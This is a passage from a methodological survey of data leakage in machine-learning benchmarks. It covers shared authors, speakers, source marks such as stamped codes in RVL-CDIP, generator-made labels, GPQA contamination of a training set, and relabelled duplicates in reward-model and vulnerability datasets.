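Geva and colleagues then held out all examples by certain writers and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, holding out groups of five less productive writers lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points in all five trials. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in some trials and rose in others.

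A drop like this could mean only that the held-out writers ask harder questions. To check, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's examples into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference to accuracy on the writer's remaining examples. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, that accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset has about 400,000 examples and 380 writers, who share the work more evenly.

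These results also show that the third condition above is too narrow. A writer of multiple-choice questions has no favourite label, since every question has one right answer. But the writer may tend to make up wrong answers in a certain way, such as keeping them short, and a model that has learned the habit can rule them out. The condition should cover any case where knowing the author changes the best guess about the label.

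Annotators who only label other people's texts need separate treatment. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which tries to predict how individual people will judge a text, uses two splits. One tests on new texts, though the same annotators can appear in both training and test data, and the other tests on new annotators, though the texts may repeat. Good results on new texts therefore don't show that a model can predict the judgments of new annotators, or vice versa.

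### The artist filter

Music researchers had met the same problem in classifying songs by genre. Many artists work in a single genre, as *Texture Selection for Automatic Music Genre Classification* (2019) explains, so a model can get the genre right by recognising the artist. The remedy is an *artist filter*, which keeps all tracks by one artist on the same side of the split. Artist filters are older than the hate-speech debate. *The GTZAN dataset* (2013), a study of a popular genre benchmark, already cites several papers on them.

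*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015) compared a random split of GTZAN with one that kept training and test artists separate. Recall was more than 30 percentage points lower for most genres with the second split. That split also corrected other faults in the dataset, so the drop may not be due to the artist filter alone. *FMA* (2016) introduced a larger music dataset with an artist filter in its official splits. The paper notes that without the filter, accuracy is too high and some methods may gain more than others, which would also distort their ranking.

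### Voices and patients: results from 2026

Recent studies of speech and medical data have found that sharing people between training and test data has effects ranging from very large to none. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect depression from recorded interviews with 189 people. They used one test set of 714 speech segments and two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One training set included 714 segments from the people in the test set, and the other included none. The design controls best for the size of the training data, which often changes when researchers switch to a stricter split.

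A model for detecting depression reached 97.65% accuracy when the training and test data shared speakers, and 58.74% when they did not. About 70% of the participants were not depressed, so the lower figure may be worse than always answering "not depressed". The same model could identify the right speaker out of 38 in 91% of cases. Training it to ignore the speaker's identity reduced this only to 67%, and its accuracy on depression stayed at 95%.

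Each person gave a single interview, so the overlapping segments share a microphone, a room and a conversation as well as a voice, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show how far a score can rise when every segment from one person has the same label.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It measures performance with $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains, which is negative when the model does worse than predicting the average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-ran published methods for recognising emotions in speech. *WAXAL* (2026) presents a corpus of speech in African languages and, for 13 of them, compares transcription errors before and after separating the training speakers from the test speakers. *Privacy-Preserving Deep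 Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) includes the same kind of check on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words.

| Task | Measure | Same people in both | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression from speech | Accuracy | 97.65% | 58.74% |
| Parkinson's severity from voice | $R^2$ | 0.105 | −0.037 |
| Seven emotions, EMO-DB | Accuracy | 92.17% | 54.43% |
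| Four emotions, EMO-DB, another method | Accuracy | 80.39% | 77.39% |
| Transcription, Whisper model | Word error rate (lower is better) | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| Spoken words, Speech Commands | Accuracy | 92.5% | 93.1% |

The pattern mostly fits the condition on labels. A person is either depressed or not throughout an interview, so a model that recognizes a voice from training can infer the label. In transcription, knowing who is speaking does little to help predict the next word, and keeping the test speakers out of the training data lowered performance only slightly.

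The emotion results are harder to interpret. In the seven-emotion experiment, the original method added altered copies of the clips before splitting the data, so the training data also contained near-duplicates of test clips. The four-emotion experiment had no such copies and lost only three points, but it also used a different model and an easier task.

### An audit of 128 time-series datasets

Overlap of this kind often can't be checked. The UCR archive is the standard collection of benchmarks for classifying time series such as heart traces and movements. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced its 128 datasets back to their original studies. For people, devices and recording sessions, they marked a split as leaking if the documentation or the data established that the training and test sets shared them. They marked it as clean if the documentation showed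 that the two sets didn't, or if each series was a separate event with no known grouping, and as unknown otherwise.

The final verdicts also take exact copies into account:

| Verdict | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Concern (leaking) | 41 |
| Unclear | 65 |
| Separated (clean) | 7 |
| Different periods of one continuing process | 7 |
| Computer-generated data, not assessed this way | 8 |

Of the 41 datasets with a concern, 17 have exact copies of test series in the training data. The other 24 have no exact copies but share a source, such as a person, with the training data. Swelam and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy only for exact copies, so they show only that shared sources could have raised the score on the other 24. They never count "unclear" as a pass, and they tag each finding to show whether it rests on a source text, the data, an inference or an assumption about how people would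 use the model.

Two UCR datasets made from the same recordings need opposite splits. In the first, the task is to identify which of several hand grasps a person is making. Its test set should use new people, but all five participants appear in both the training and test data. In the second, the task is to identify which of the five people is making the grasp, so the test set must use new recordings of people from the training data. This split also fails, because each person took part in only one session.

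### When a model may know the author

A platform usually knows who wrote a post, and people who have posted hate speech often do so again. Chaudhry and Lease argue that a moderation system should use this information. They gave their model each author's 20 latest tweets alongside the tweet to be classified. On the Waseem data, the extra tweets raised macro F1 from 80.3 to 87.6 when the data was split by tweet, but only from 61.1 to 63.6 when it was split by user. On the Davidson data, they made almost no difference under either split.

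Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, profiled each author by their place in the network of who follows whom. Adding these profiles raised F1 on the Waseem data by about 4 points overall, and by more than 10 on sexist tweets. The researchers split the data only by tweet, so the result doesn't show how much a profile would help with an author whose tweets the model has never seen.

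This is a good argument for building author information into a system but a weaker one for splitting by tweet, and Chaudhry and Lease warn against confusing the two. Under a random split, the amount of information a model gets about an author depends on how many of that author's tweets happen to land in the training data, not on how much a platform would have.

For T, the argument applies to the claim about new posts by known authors, provided that the forum will have *labelled* posts by those authors. Their training posts should also be older than their test posts. Chaudhry and Lease acknowledge that their own set-up does not ensure this, because an author's latest tweets may be newer than the tweet to be classified. A split by time would fix this. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) rejects such splits for brain scans because the same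 patients return in the test data. That is a sound reason when the claim is about new patients, but not when the model keeps serving the same patient, as in Little's wearable device.

The argument fails for new members, including banned users who return under another account, a problem Chaudhry and Lease describe as common. A forum has both old and new members, so it should have a separate score for each group. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) does this for photographs of the retina, reporting separate results for patients whose other eye was in the training data and for patients who were not in it at all.

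### Checking authorship when names are missing

As with copied items, separating people within each corpus is not enough when a researcher pools several corpora. *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) combines several collections of impaired speech and keeps speakers separate across all of them. This requires knowing who the speakers are, which matching identifiers alone can't establish, since "speaker 01" in two corpora is probably two people.

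Many text datasets leave out user names to protect privacy. The simplest way to find out which texts share an author is to ask the datasets' owners. Arango and colleagues asked two teams which tweets came from the same user. The Davidson team told them, but the SemEval team declined, citing privacy law and the view that hate-speech detection should be about language and not users. Without that information, however, outsiders cannot test whether a model has learned to detect hateful language or to recognize particular users.

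If a corpus gives post identifiers, a researcher can look up the authors for as long as the posts exist. Waseem and Hovy released identifiers for 16,907 tweets. Mishra and colleagues could retrieve 16,202, Arango and colleagues 14,949, and Chaudhry and Lease about 10,100. Of the 1,851 racist tweets that Arango and colleagues had found, only six were still available to Chaudhry and Lease. It is worth recording the authors, or at least a code for each, when first downloading such a corpus.

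Researchers can directly compare hashed author names from two corpora if both teams used the same hash function and the same secret key, or no key. If the keys differ, the same person has unrelated codes in the two corpora, so finding no matches doesn't show that the corpora have no authors in common. The corpus owners can then re-hash both lists of names with a common key and report the overlap without revealing any names.

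When a dataset lacks patient identifiers, an older release of the same images sometimes still has them. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a benchmark of brain-tumour scans that has no patient numbers. Some of its images came from an earlier collection of 3,064 scans from 233 patients, which does include patient numbers. Matching the images identified the patient for 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of those 201 had another scan of the same patient in the training data. The patients in the other 1,399 test images remain unidentified. Even recorded identifiers may be unreliable. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), which uses the same 3,064 scans, could not independently verify that different numbers mean different patients.

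When the datasets have no identifiers to recover, a model that recognises authors can search for likely matches. Results from Geva and colleagues and from Yeh and colleagues suggest this works well for voices and prolific writers. It works poorly for people who wrote only a few short texts, and it can mistake a shared topic for a shared author. A researcher should first test the model on pairs of posts with known authors, and treat its matches as leads to follow up.

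Missing author identifiers can also hide overlap between training and test data. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) split 286,994 Reddit posts by author and reported no overlapping authors. However, the comparison group, which made up half of the posts, had no consistent user identifiers. A program that assigns each unidentified post to a new author will never find overlap among those posts, so author overlap for that half should be reported as unknown.

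## Shared sources: corpora built from the same material or by the same process

Two corpora can have no items and no authors in common and still not be independent. Their builders may have drawn on the same website, followed the same labelling rules or used the same language model to write the text. A model can then learn something about how people made the data that helps on the test set and nowhere else. This is a *shared source*, and it takes four forms. For the test set T of forum posts, they would look like this:

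- **The same raw material:** a corpus holds other posts from T's forum.
- **The same makers and guidelines:** the team that labelled T collects posts from a different forum and labels them by the same rules.
- **The same template or generating model:** a language model wrote some of T's posts, and the same model wrote the posts in a corpus.
- **Direct descent:** someone builds a corpus out of T's own dataset, for instance by rewriting its posts or uploading them again under a new name.

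Direct descent is the most serious of these because the new corpus may contain the test items themselves.

### How a source mark can stand in for the label

A source mark is any feature of an input that reveals where it came from, such as a page layout, a standard footer or a recurring topic. It can inflate a score just as an author's style can, but the same mark can appear in posts by thousands of people on one website, so splitting the data by author does not prevent this.

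Suppose that T's forum adds a reminder of the rules to every post on its politics board, and that 300 of T's 1,000 posts are abusive. The reminder appears on 240 of the abusive posts and 35 of the harmless ones. A model that labels a post abusive only if it contains the reminder would get 240 abusive and 665 harmless posts right, an accuracy of 90.5%. On a forum with the same rate of abuse but no reminders, it would label every post harmless and score 70%. Even if the reminder were deleted from all the posts, a model could still rely on their topic, for example by treating any mention of an election as a sign of abuse.

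### The stamps on RVL-CDIP pages

Larson and Leach (2026) provide the best measurements of a source mark in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents. RVL-CDIP has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and CVs. The pages all come from an archive of about seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. The parties to the lawsuits stamped identification codes on the pages to keep track of them, and 92% of the pages in a large sample have at least one code.

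Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, though the codes themselves don't specify one. This may be because the companies numbered whole files of similar papers together. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. A classifier given only features of the codes, such as their position, format and nearest numbers in the training data, was right 69.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Another reached 68.8% using only the file names, which contain the same numbers.

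Models may not use a cue even when it predicts the label, so Larson and Leach tested whether they did by painting over the codes, first on the test pages only and then on the training pages too. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training and testing on pages with the codes visible.

| Models | Codes erased from test pages | Codes erased from training and test pages |
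|---|---|---|
| Seven image models | −3.1 to −4.8 | −0.5 to −1.0 |
| Two text models | −1.4 and −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Two models that use text and its position on the page | −1.5 and −2.1 | −0.8 and −0.3 |
| Donut, a published model | −11.0 | Not retrained |
| Five models never trained on RVL-CDIP | +0.3 to +1.8 | Not applicable |

The last row is a control. Models that had never learned the codes did slightly better without them, so erasing the codes did not make the pages harder to classify. (Folder covers are an exception, since some are almost blank without their code.)

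The first column of results shows how much a trained model relies on the codes. The second comes closer to measuring inflation, because it compares the same method with and without the codes. Inflation was at most one point for the retrained models. Donut's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, but a version trained on clean pages might have recovered most of that loss.

Erasing the codes hurt the image models most on pages with doubtful labels. Their scores fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 test pages that fitted no category, fitted several or were too ambiguous to settle, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. When a page's content did not support its label, the models could still predict the label from the page's place in the archive.

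Other datasets from the archive have the same marks. In Tobacco3482, for example, 92.8% of pages have a code. A good score on Tobacco3482 therefore adds little evidence that a model trained on RVL-CDIP can classify documents from other sources. Of 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, 29 test document classification only on datasets from this archive.

### News publishers

Datasets for detecting unreliable news often give every article the rating of the site that published it, so a model can do well by identifying an article's site and predicting that site's rating. Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) by splitting the data so that no site had articles in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every model they tried.

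The lower score underestimates the performance of a model used only on articles from sites that people have already rated, but for those articles a list of the sites and their ratings would work as well without a model.

### Shared guidelines and shared mistakes

Using the same guidelines for a training corpus and T is often an advantage. A corpus whose labellers defined abuse differently from T's would teach the model the wrong rules. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) deliberately copies the process behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software projects. Its 2,438 training tasks come from 11 code repositories that SWE-bench does not use. A model trained on them practises the type of task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call training on the test task, but does not see the tested projects.

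Problems arise when the same process makes the same mistakes in the training and test data. Larson and Leach had seven volunteers check all 400,000 labels in RVL-CDIP by hand, which took about two years. They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels, and in almost a third of those in the "letter" category. Most of the documents mislabeled "letter" that they could assign to another category were memos.

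LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate models, was trained on the original labels. On 1,166 test pages whose labels were corrected, it predicted the old, wrong label for 75.8% and the corrected one for only 15.7%. Under the original test labels, those wrong predictions counted as correct.

Retraining on corrected labels raised the image models' accuracy by at most 4 points on the corrected test set, but by 10 to 16 points on a new set of 1,002 documents from other sources. Evaluation on the original test set had missed most of the harm from the wrong labels. Splitting the data by document, author or publisher would not have exposed this harm, because such mistakes can occur in every part of a dataset.

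### Templates and generating models

Larson and Leach count two invoices on the same printed form as near-duplicates even if the customers, dates and prices differ, because layout largely determines what type of document a page is. By this rule, 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data. The rate is 82.2% for specifications, which usually follow a standard form, and 4.0% for handwritten pages. A new random split would not help, since the validation pages match at almost the same rate as the test pages.

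Leaving out the matched test pages lowered the accuracy of models trained on corrected labels by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The matches include both copies of a page and different pages on the same form, so the effect of shared templates alone is unknown. A company that will keep receiving invoices on the same forms has no reason to exclude them from its test.

A shared generating model can have a similar effect when it writes the labels. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, collected 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware, such as memory modules and power supplies. Models, chiefly the vision-language model Qwen3.5, labelled the training images, and human annotators labelled the test images. The researchers normally kept near-duplicates of test images out of the training data. In one experiment they put them back, which gave 37% of the test images a near-duplicate in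 training. They then scored the classifier in two ways:

| Who labelled the test images | Gain from near-duplicates in training |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | Less than 0.1 points |
| The same models that labelled the training data | 3.0 points |

A classifier that memorises a training photograph also memorises its label, even if the label is wrong. If the model that produced that label also labels a copy of the photograph in the test set, it will probably repeat any mistake, and the classifier's wrong answer will be marked correct. Comparing the classifier's answers with human labels exposes the mistake.

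The effect of adding training data also depended on the test labels. Accuracy on human labels levelled off after about a quarter of the training data, while scores on model-made labels kept rising. A team with only model-made test labels would have wrongly concluded that it needed more data rather than better labels. Even the human labels were not fully independent, because the annotators saw class suggestions from the labelling models before answering.

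### Direct descent under another name

Public datasets often reappear as new versions or re-uploads. Lobandi and colleagues also audited nine public collections of e-waste photographs and found that 49% of the unique images had a near-duplicate in another collection. Nearly all of these images were in three collections that are versions or re-uploads of one another. In one of the three, 19,122 of 19,130 images had a match elsewhere. Someone who trained on one of these three collections and tested on another would mostly be testing on training photographs.

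A dataset derived from another is harder to recognize when the text has been rephrased. In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model. Its training data included QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to contain rephrased questions from the *training* splits of 25 benchmarks. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outsiders who examined the published data also found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. These included questions from GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's best-known subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

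The cause was that the dataset site Hugging Face lists all of GPQA's questions under the default name "train", although GPQA has no training split. The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name, so it selected the test questions as training data. An audit found the same error for three more benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

During training, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. Nothing in the training curves looked suspicious, because there was no sudden jump and scores on other benchmarks rose by similar amounts. The Decoder's original article had reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture, and presented it as a benefit of the consortium's data mix. Measuring how much of that lead came from the leaked questions would require another training run without them. The consortium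 removed GPQA from its results for all the models it compared, and says that their ranking did not change. One of its partners, which is not an independent party, also confirmed the results on test data that the partner had kept private.

### Why separate repositories do not prove independence

For coding benchmarks, developers often check whether the training tasks come from the same repositories as the test tasks. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-smith, a large set of bug-fixing tasks, in *ThunderSync*, a paper on faster training of AI agents. They converted the names of copied repositories back to the originals and found that none of SWE-smith's 131 repositories was among the 12 in their test benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

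The two datasets share no repositories, but text from the test set still helped to shape the training data. SWE-smith's builders put bugs into working code and needed a written report of each one. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes four methods for producing these reports. In one, the builders showed a language model the bug, the tests it broke and a randomly chosen problem statement from SWE-bench Verified, and asked it to describe the bug in the style of that statement. Kang and colleagues conclude that using separate repositories does not guarantee that the training tasks are independent of the benchmark.

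This is a weak form of descent, because the new report describes a different bug in a different project and the prompt did not include the solution to the test problem. Unless the language model copied parts of the example into the reports, a model trained on them would mainly learn what SWE-bench's problem statements look like, which is more like practicing the task than knowing the answers. This is much less serious than the GPQA case, where the training data contained paraphrases of the test questions.

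### A new source can also be harder

A model may do worse on data from a new source because it relied on features specific to the old one, or because the new data is harder. The E-Waste-Bench results are a reason not to assume the first explanation. One classifier was right on 84.7% of 297 product-catalogue photographs but only 42.1% of 178 photographs from marketplaces and auctions. Both groups are small, and sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of about 81% to 89% and 35% to 49% respectively, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

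Sharing a web page with the training data mattered much less. When Lobandi and colleagues removed every training image from the same page as a test image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The kind of photograph seems to explain the 43-point gap better. Catalogues show clean parts one at a time, whereas sellers photograph parts that are stacked, damaged or half hidden. Accuracy was 67% on test images that annotators called normal, 56% on partly hidden parts and 52% on parts seen from an unusual angle. The two groups may also show different parts, some harder to recognise than others.

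However, removing images from the same *page* still leaves other images from the same *website*, with the same backgrounds and lighting. Only a test on websites that supplied no training images would show how much the classifier relies on these shared features.

A model that has never trained on either source can help to separate the two explanations. Larson and Leach tested image models with and without RVL-CDIP training on the original test set and on 1,002 documents from other sources. The seven models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 22 to 28 points lower on the new documents, while the four without that training scored 36 to 41 points higher, so the new documents were not harder in themselves. Even after retraining on corrected labels, the RVL-CDIP image models remained 9 to 20 points less accurate on the new documents, which suggests that they had adapted to the look of old scans. Erasing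 the identification codes from the training pages made these retrained models another 1.4 to 3.3 points worse on the new documents, so removing one known mark does not replace testing on another source.

### How to trace a dataset's ancestry

Most of the links described above would not show up in a dataset's name or its list of repositories. Finding them requires tracing the corpus back to the material and tools its builders used.

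1. **Identify the exact version.** The original SWE-smith paper describes 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, while the release that Kang and colleagues used has 50,908 tasks from 131. A check of one version does not cover the other, so the record should include the version number or a hash of the files.

2. **List every component and find its original publication.** A collection such as QA-base has dozens of parents, each with its own splits. The original paper usually says which items are for testing, whereas a file label such as "train" may be a default. After the GPQA incident, the Soofi consortium began checking each component against a list of permitted splits based on the original publications.

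3. **Convert names and identifiers to a common form.** Copied repositories and re-uploaded datasets often have new names. Original identifiers can survive in unexpected places, as in RVL-CDIP, where the file paths contain each document's number in the tobacco archive. Tobacco3482's file names follow the same convention, so a researcher can look for documents that appear in both.

4. **Read how the builders made the data.** The link between SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified is in an appendix about writing bug reports. Prompts, style examples, seed questions and the names of any models that wrote text or labels all belong in the record.

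5. **Compare the contents, including those of sources that seem safe.** In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic test items shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data, because both came from one pool of puzzles called ProofWriter. The developers' original script had checked the other sources but skipped this one, which they assumed was used only for testing. Removing the 175 items changed the scores of different versions of the model by anything from 0.7 to 22.2 points. Some of that may reflect the difficulty of the remaining puzzles, but changes this uneven can alter which version looks best.

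6. **Group related items into source families.** Kang and colleagues apply this rule to SETA-Env, a set of 4,567 command-line tasks, 1,312 of which are altered versions of other tasks. An original and all its altered versions form one family, even if the original is missing from the release. The whole family goes into either the training or the development data. If any member turns out to derive from the test benchmark, the entire family is excluded.

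The family rule is useful because text searches find only some rewrites. Suppose a corpus contains five rewrites of one of T's posts and a search finds only the closest. Removing the whole family also takes out the four that the search missed. The rule works only if the corpus's builders recorded which original each item came from. When they did not, Kang and colleagues look for possible rewrites, inspect their sources by hand, and record doubtful cases as unresolved rather than clean.

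## The same inputs with different labels

A search for near-duplicates would find the 200 posts that corpus C shares with T. It is harder to tell whether they matter, because another team labelled C's copies under its own guideline. A *relabelled input* is one that appears in two corpora whose builders labelled it separately. Whether training on relabelled inputs leaks test answers depends on how the two sets of labels relate.

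### Agreement, consistent differences and irregular conflicts

Suppose T's guideline counts a post as abusive only if it insults somebody, while C's guideline also counts swearing at nobody in particular. The two labels for a shared post can then relate in three ways:

- **They agree.** Both teams mark a personal insult as abusive and a recipe as harmless.
- **They differ by a consistent rule.** A post that curses the weather is abusive in C and harmless in T. Anyone who knows both guidelines can work out T's label from C's label and the text.
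- **They conflict irregularly.** The teams read a sarcastic post differently, or an annotator clicked the wrong button. Nothing in the text shows which label T's team chose.

Most relabelled corpora probably contain a mixture of systematic and random disagreements. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind a corpus has. If two teams agree on 80% of posts, their disagreements on the other 20% could follow a simple rule or be pure noise.

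### Does a different answer prevent leakage?

The argument for keeping C is that a copied test item leaks only by giving the model the test answer, and that C's answers are not T's. If both premises are true, C's copies are harmless.

C's labels can match T's even though a different team assigned them. Two teams that set out to find abuse will agree on most clear cases, even if their guidelines differ on the rest. If they agree on 90% of the 200 shared posts, C contains T's label for 180 of them, and for those posts C is no different from corpus A.

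The premise about copying fails when a rule converts one corpus's labels into the other's. In an extreme case, C's files might use 0 for abusive and 1 for harmless, while T's files do the reverse. The labels would never match, but a model that learned to reverse them could get all 200 posts right. To learn the rule, it would need something like T's own training split, with each training example marked by corpus.

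Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A model that has memorised a wrong label may repeat it in the test, and its score will then be lower than it would be on new posts. This probably explains why a standard classifier did so badly on the ImageNet images that Ramos and colleagues found in the training data under a second label. Irregular conflicts make *inflation* less likely, but they do so by adding wrong answers.

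### How corpus C changes the score

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a model that simply repeats what it has memorised. Let $s$ be the share of the test set that also appears in C, $b$ the accuracy the model would have had on those posts without C, and $r$ the agreement rate, meaning the share of those posts on which C's label equals T's. A model that repeats C's label on every shared post gets exactly a fraction $r$ of them right, so the total score changes by

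$$\Delta = s\,(r-b).$$

For C, $s$ is 200/1,000, or 0.2. With a baseline $b$ of 80%, an agreement rate of 95% raises the total score by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, and an agreement rate of 60% lowers it by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. So the same overlap can raise or lower a score, and it has no effect when $r$ equals $b$.

An agreement rate of 60% would be very low for this task. If 30% of the posts are abusive, two teams that each called a random 30% of posts abusive would already agree on 58% of them. But for a more accurate model, a much higher agreement rate can still do damage:

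| Agreement rate | Change if baseline is 80% | Change if baseline is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +4 points | +1 point |
| 95% | +3 points | No change |
| 80% | No change | −3 points |
| 60% | −4 points | −7 points |

The overlap can make a score unsound without changing the total. At $r = b = 80\%$, the total stays the same, but a fifth of it now measures memory. The overlap can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose one model would get 70% of the shared posts right without C and another would get 90%. If both repeat C's labels at $r = 95\%$, the weaker model's total rises by 5 points and the stronger model's by 1, so the gap shrinks by 4 points.

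Real models repeat only some of the labels they were trained on. If a model repeats C's label on a fraction $m$ of the shared posts, and those posts are typical of the 200, the change is $m$ times as large. A researcher can compute $r$ in minutes by comparing the two label files, but needs to run a training experiment to find $m$.

### A reward model that scored higher without the overlap

In 2024, a reward model's benchmark score rose after developers removed suspect data. Reward models score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give answers that people prefer. They usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The RewardBench benchmark tests them on similar pairs by counting how often the chosen answer gets the higher score.

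In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger one ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, one part of the training data, might overlap with RewardBench prompts. The language model Llama 3.1 405B had generated that part, and a separate reward model had picked the chosen and rejected answers. Any shared prompts therefore had answers and preferences that came from different processes in the two datasets. The maintainers suspected that the benchmark's prompts were in Llama's training data, though nobody established this.

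The maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of at least seven words, flagged 5,402 prompts in version 0.1, the original data. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs in version 0.2, and retrained both models. The table gives RewardBench scores for the 8-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models.

| Category | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
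|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |

Both averages rose by about half a point. In version 0.2, 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the training data, down from 673. To check whether this remaining overlap mattered, the developers retrained without any matched pairs and got virtually the same results. They also read through the suspect prompts and saw no obvious difference from the others.

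Their explanation is that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences unlike those that RewardBench rewards. This would fit the calculation for corpus C, because a model that is already right more than 90% of the time can be made worse by labels that are only occasionally wrong. But they did not compare the removed preferences with the benchmark's, so the explanation is untested. The retraining may also have differed in its use of early stopping, which ends training when a validation score stops improving, because the paper mentions it only for the retrained models. The paper also gives a single score for each version, so it is unclear how much of a half-point gain is chance. The case is good evidence that removing the overlap did not lower the scores, but only weak evidence that the overlap had lowered them.

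*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a follow-up paper by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes RewardBench 2 as a harder test in which a model picks the best of several answers, some of them very similar, instead of the better of two. The version 0.2 models, which scored 94.3 and 93.1 on the original RewardBench, score 75.3 and 71.8 on the new one. A harder task lowers scores by itself, so this drop doesn't show that leakage had inflated the old scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also report that 16 of the top 20 models on the old leaderboard had the same base model or very similar training data. An overlap between one popular dataset and the test set could therefore have affected much of the ranking.

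### Functions listed as both safe and vulnerable

In datasets for detecting software vulnerabilities, the same code is sometimes labelled both safe and vulnerable. In *Direction for Detection*, a survey of the field, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2026) trace this to how dataset builders collect labels. They look for code changes that fixed a security flaw, then label each function a change touched as vulnerable before the change and safe after it.

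Suppose one fix turns version 1 of a function into version 2, and a later fix turns version 2 into version 3. Version 2 is labeled "safe" because of the earlier fix and "vulnerable" because of the later one. If the later fix removed a real flaw, "vulnerable" is correct, and "safe" meant only that an earlier flaw was gone. A dataset builder who kept the dates could resolve the conflict by treating any version that a later security fix changed as vulnerable. Without the dates, a model cannot determine which label is right. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test set, a model that remembers the function will predict the training label, which doesn't match the test label.

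Many labels in these datasets are wrong even where the datasets don't conflict, partly because a security fix often changes functions that had nothing to do with the flaw. Ristea and colleagues cite two manual reviews of samples from popular datasets. One found that 45% of the labels in Big-Vul and 20% of those in Devign were wrong. The other looked for functions wrongly labelled vulnerable and put the rates at 61% for Big-Vul and 50% for Devign. A high agreement rate between two datasets may therefore just mean that both contain the same wrong labels, taken from the same fixes.

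Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, provide a rare measurement of how relabelled copies affect scores. They examined VulRepair, a dataset for *repairing* vulnerabilities that merges Big-Vul with another collection called CVEfixes. Each input is a flawed function tagged with its type of weakness, and the model has to write the repair. Because the two collections overlap, many functions appear twice, sometimes with different tags. The tags differ partly because the official vulnerability database changed some of them between the dates when the two teams collected their data.

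Yadav and Wilson removed the overlap from the test set in two steps, first the exact copies and then the copies with a different tag. They retrained four models at each step and averaged the results of six training runs. The table gives the percentage of functions that each model repaired exactly as the human programmers had.

| Test set | VulRepair | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
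| As published | 40.4 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Without exact copies | 13.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Without relabelled copies either | 10.3 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Exact copies accounted for most of the inflation, but relabelled copies added to it. The last step removed 147 of 819 test functions and slightly reduced the training set, from 5,183 functions to 4,918. If the smaller training set did not affect the scores, the models must have repaired 22% to 26% of the 147 relabelled functions, compared with 5% to 10% of the rest. When Yadav and Wilson instead removed the overlapping functions from the training set, scores again fell at both steps.

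So leakage still helped the models when the code they had seen carried a different tag. But the tag is part of the input here, and the correct repair is the same in both copies, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the answers themselves conflict.

### The same news articles under two theories of discourse

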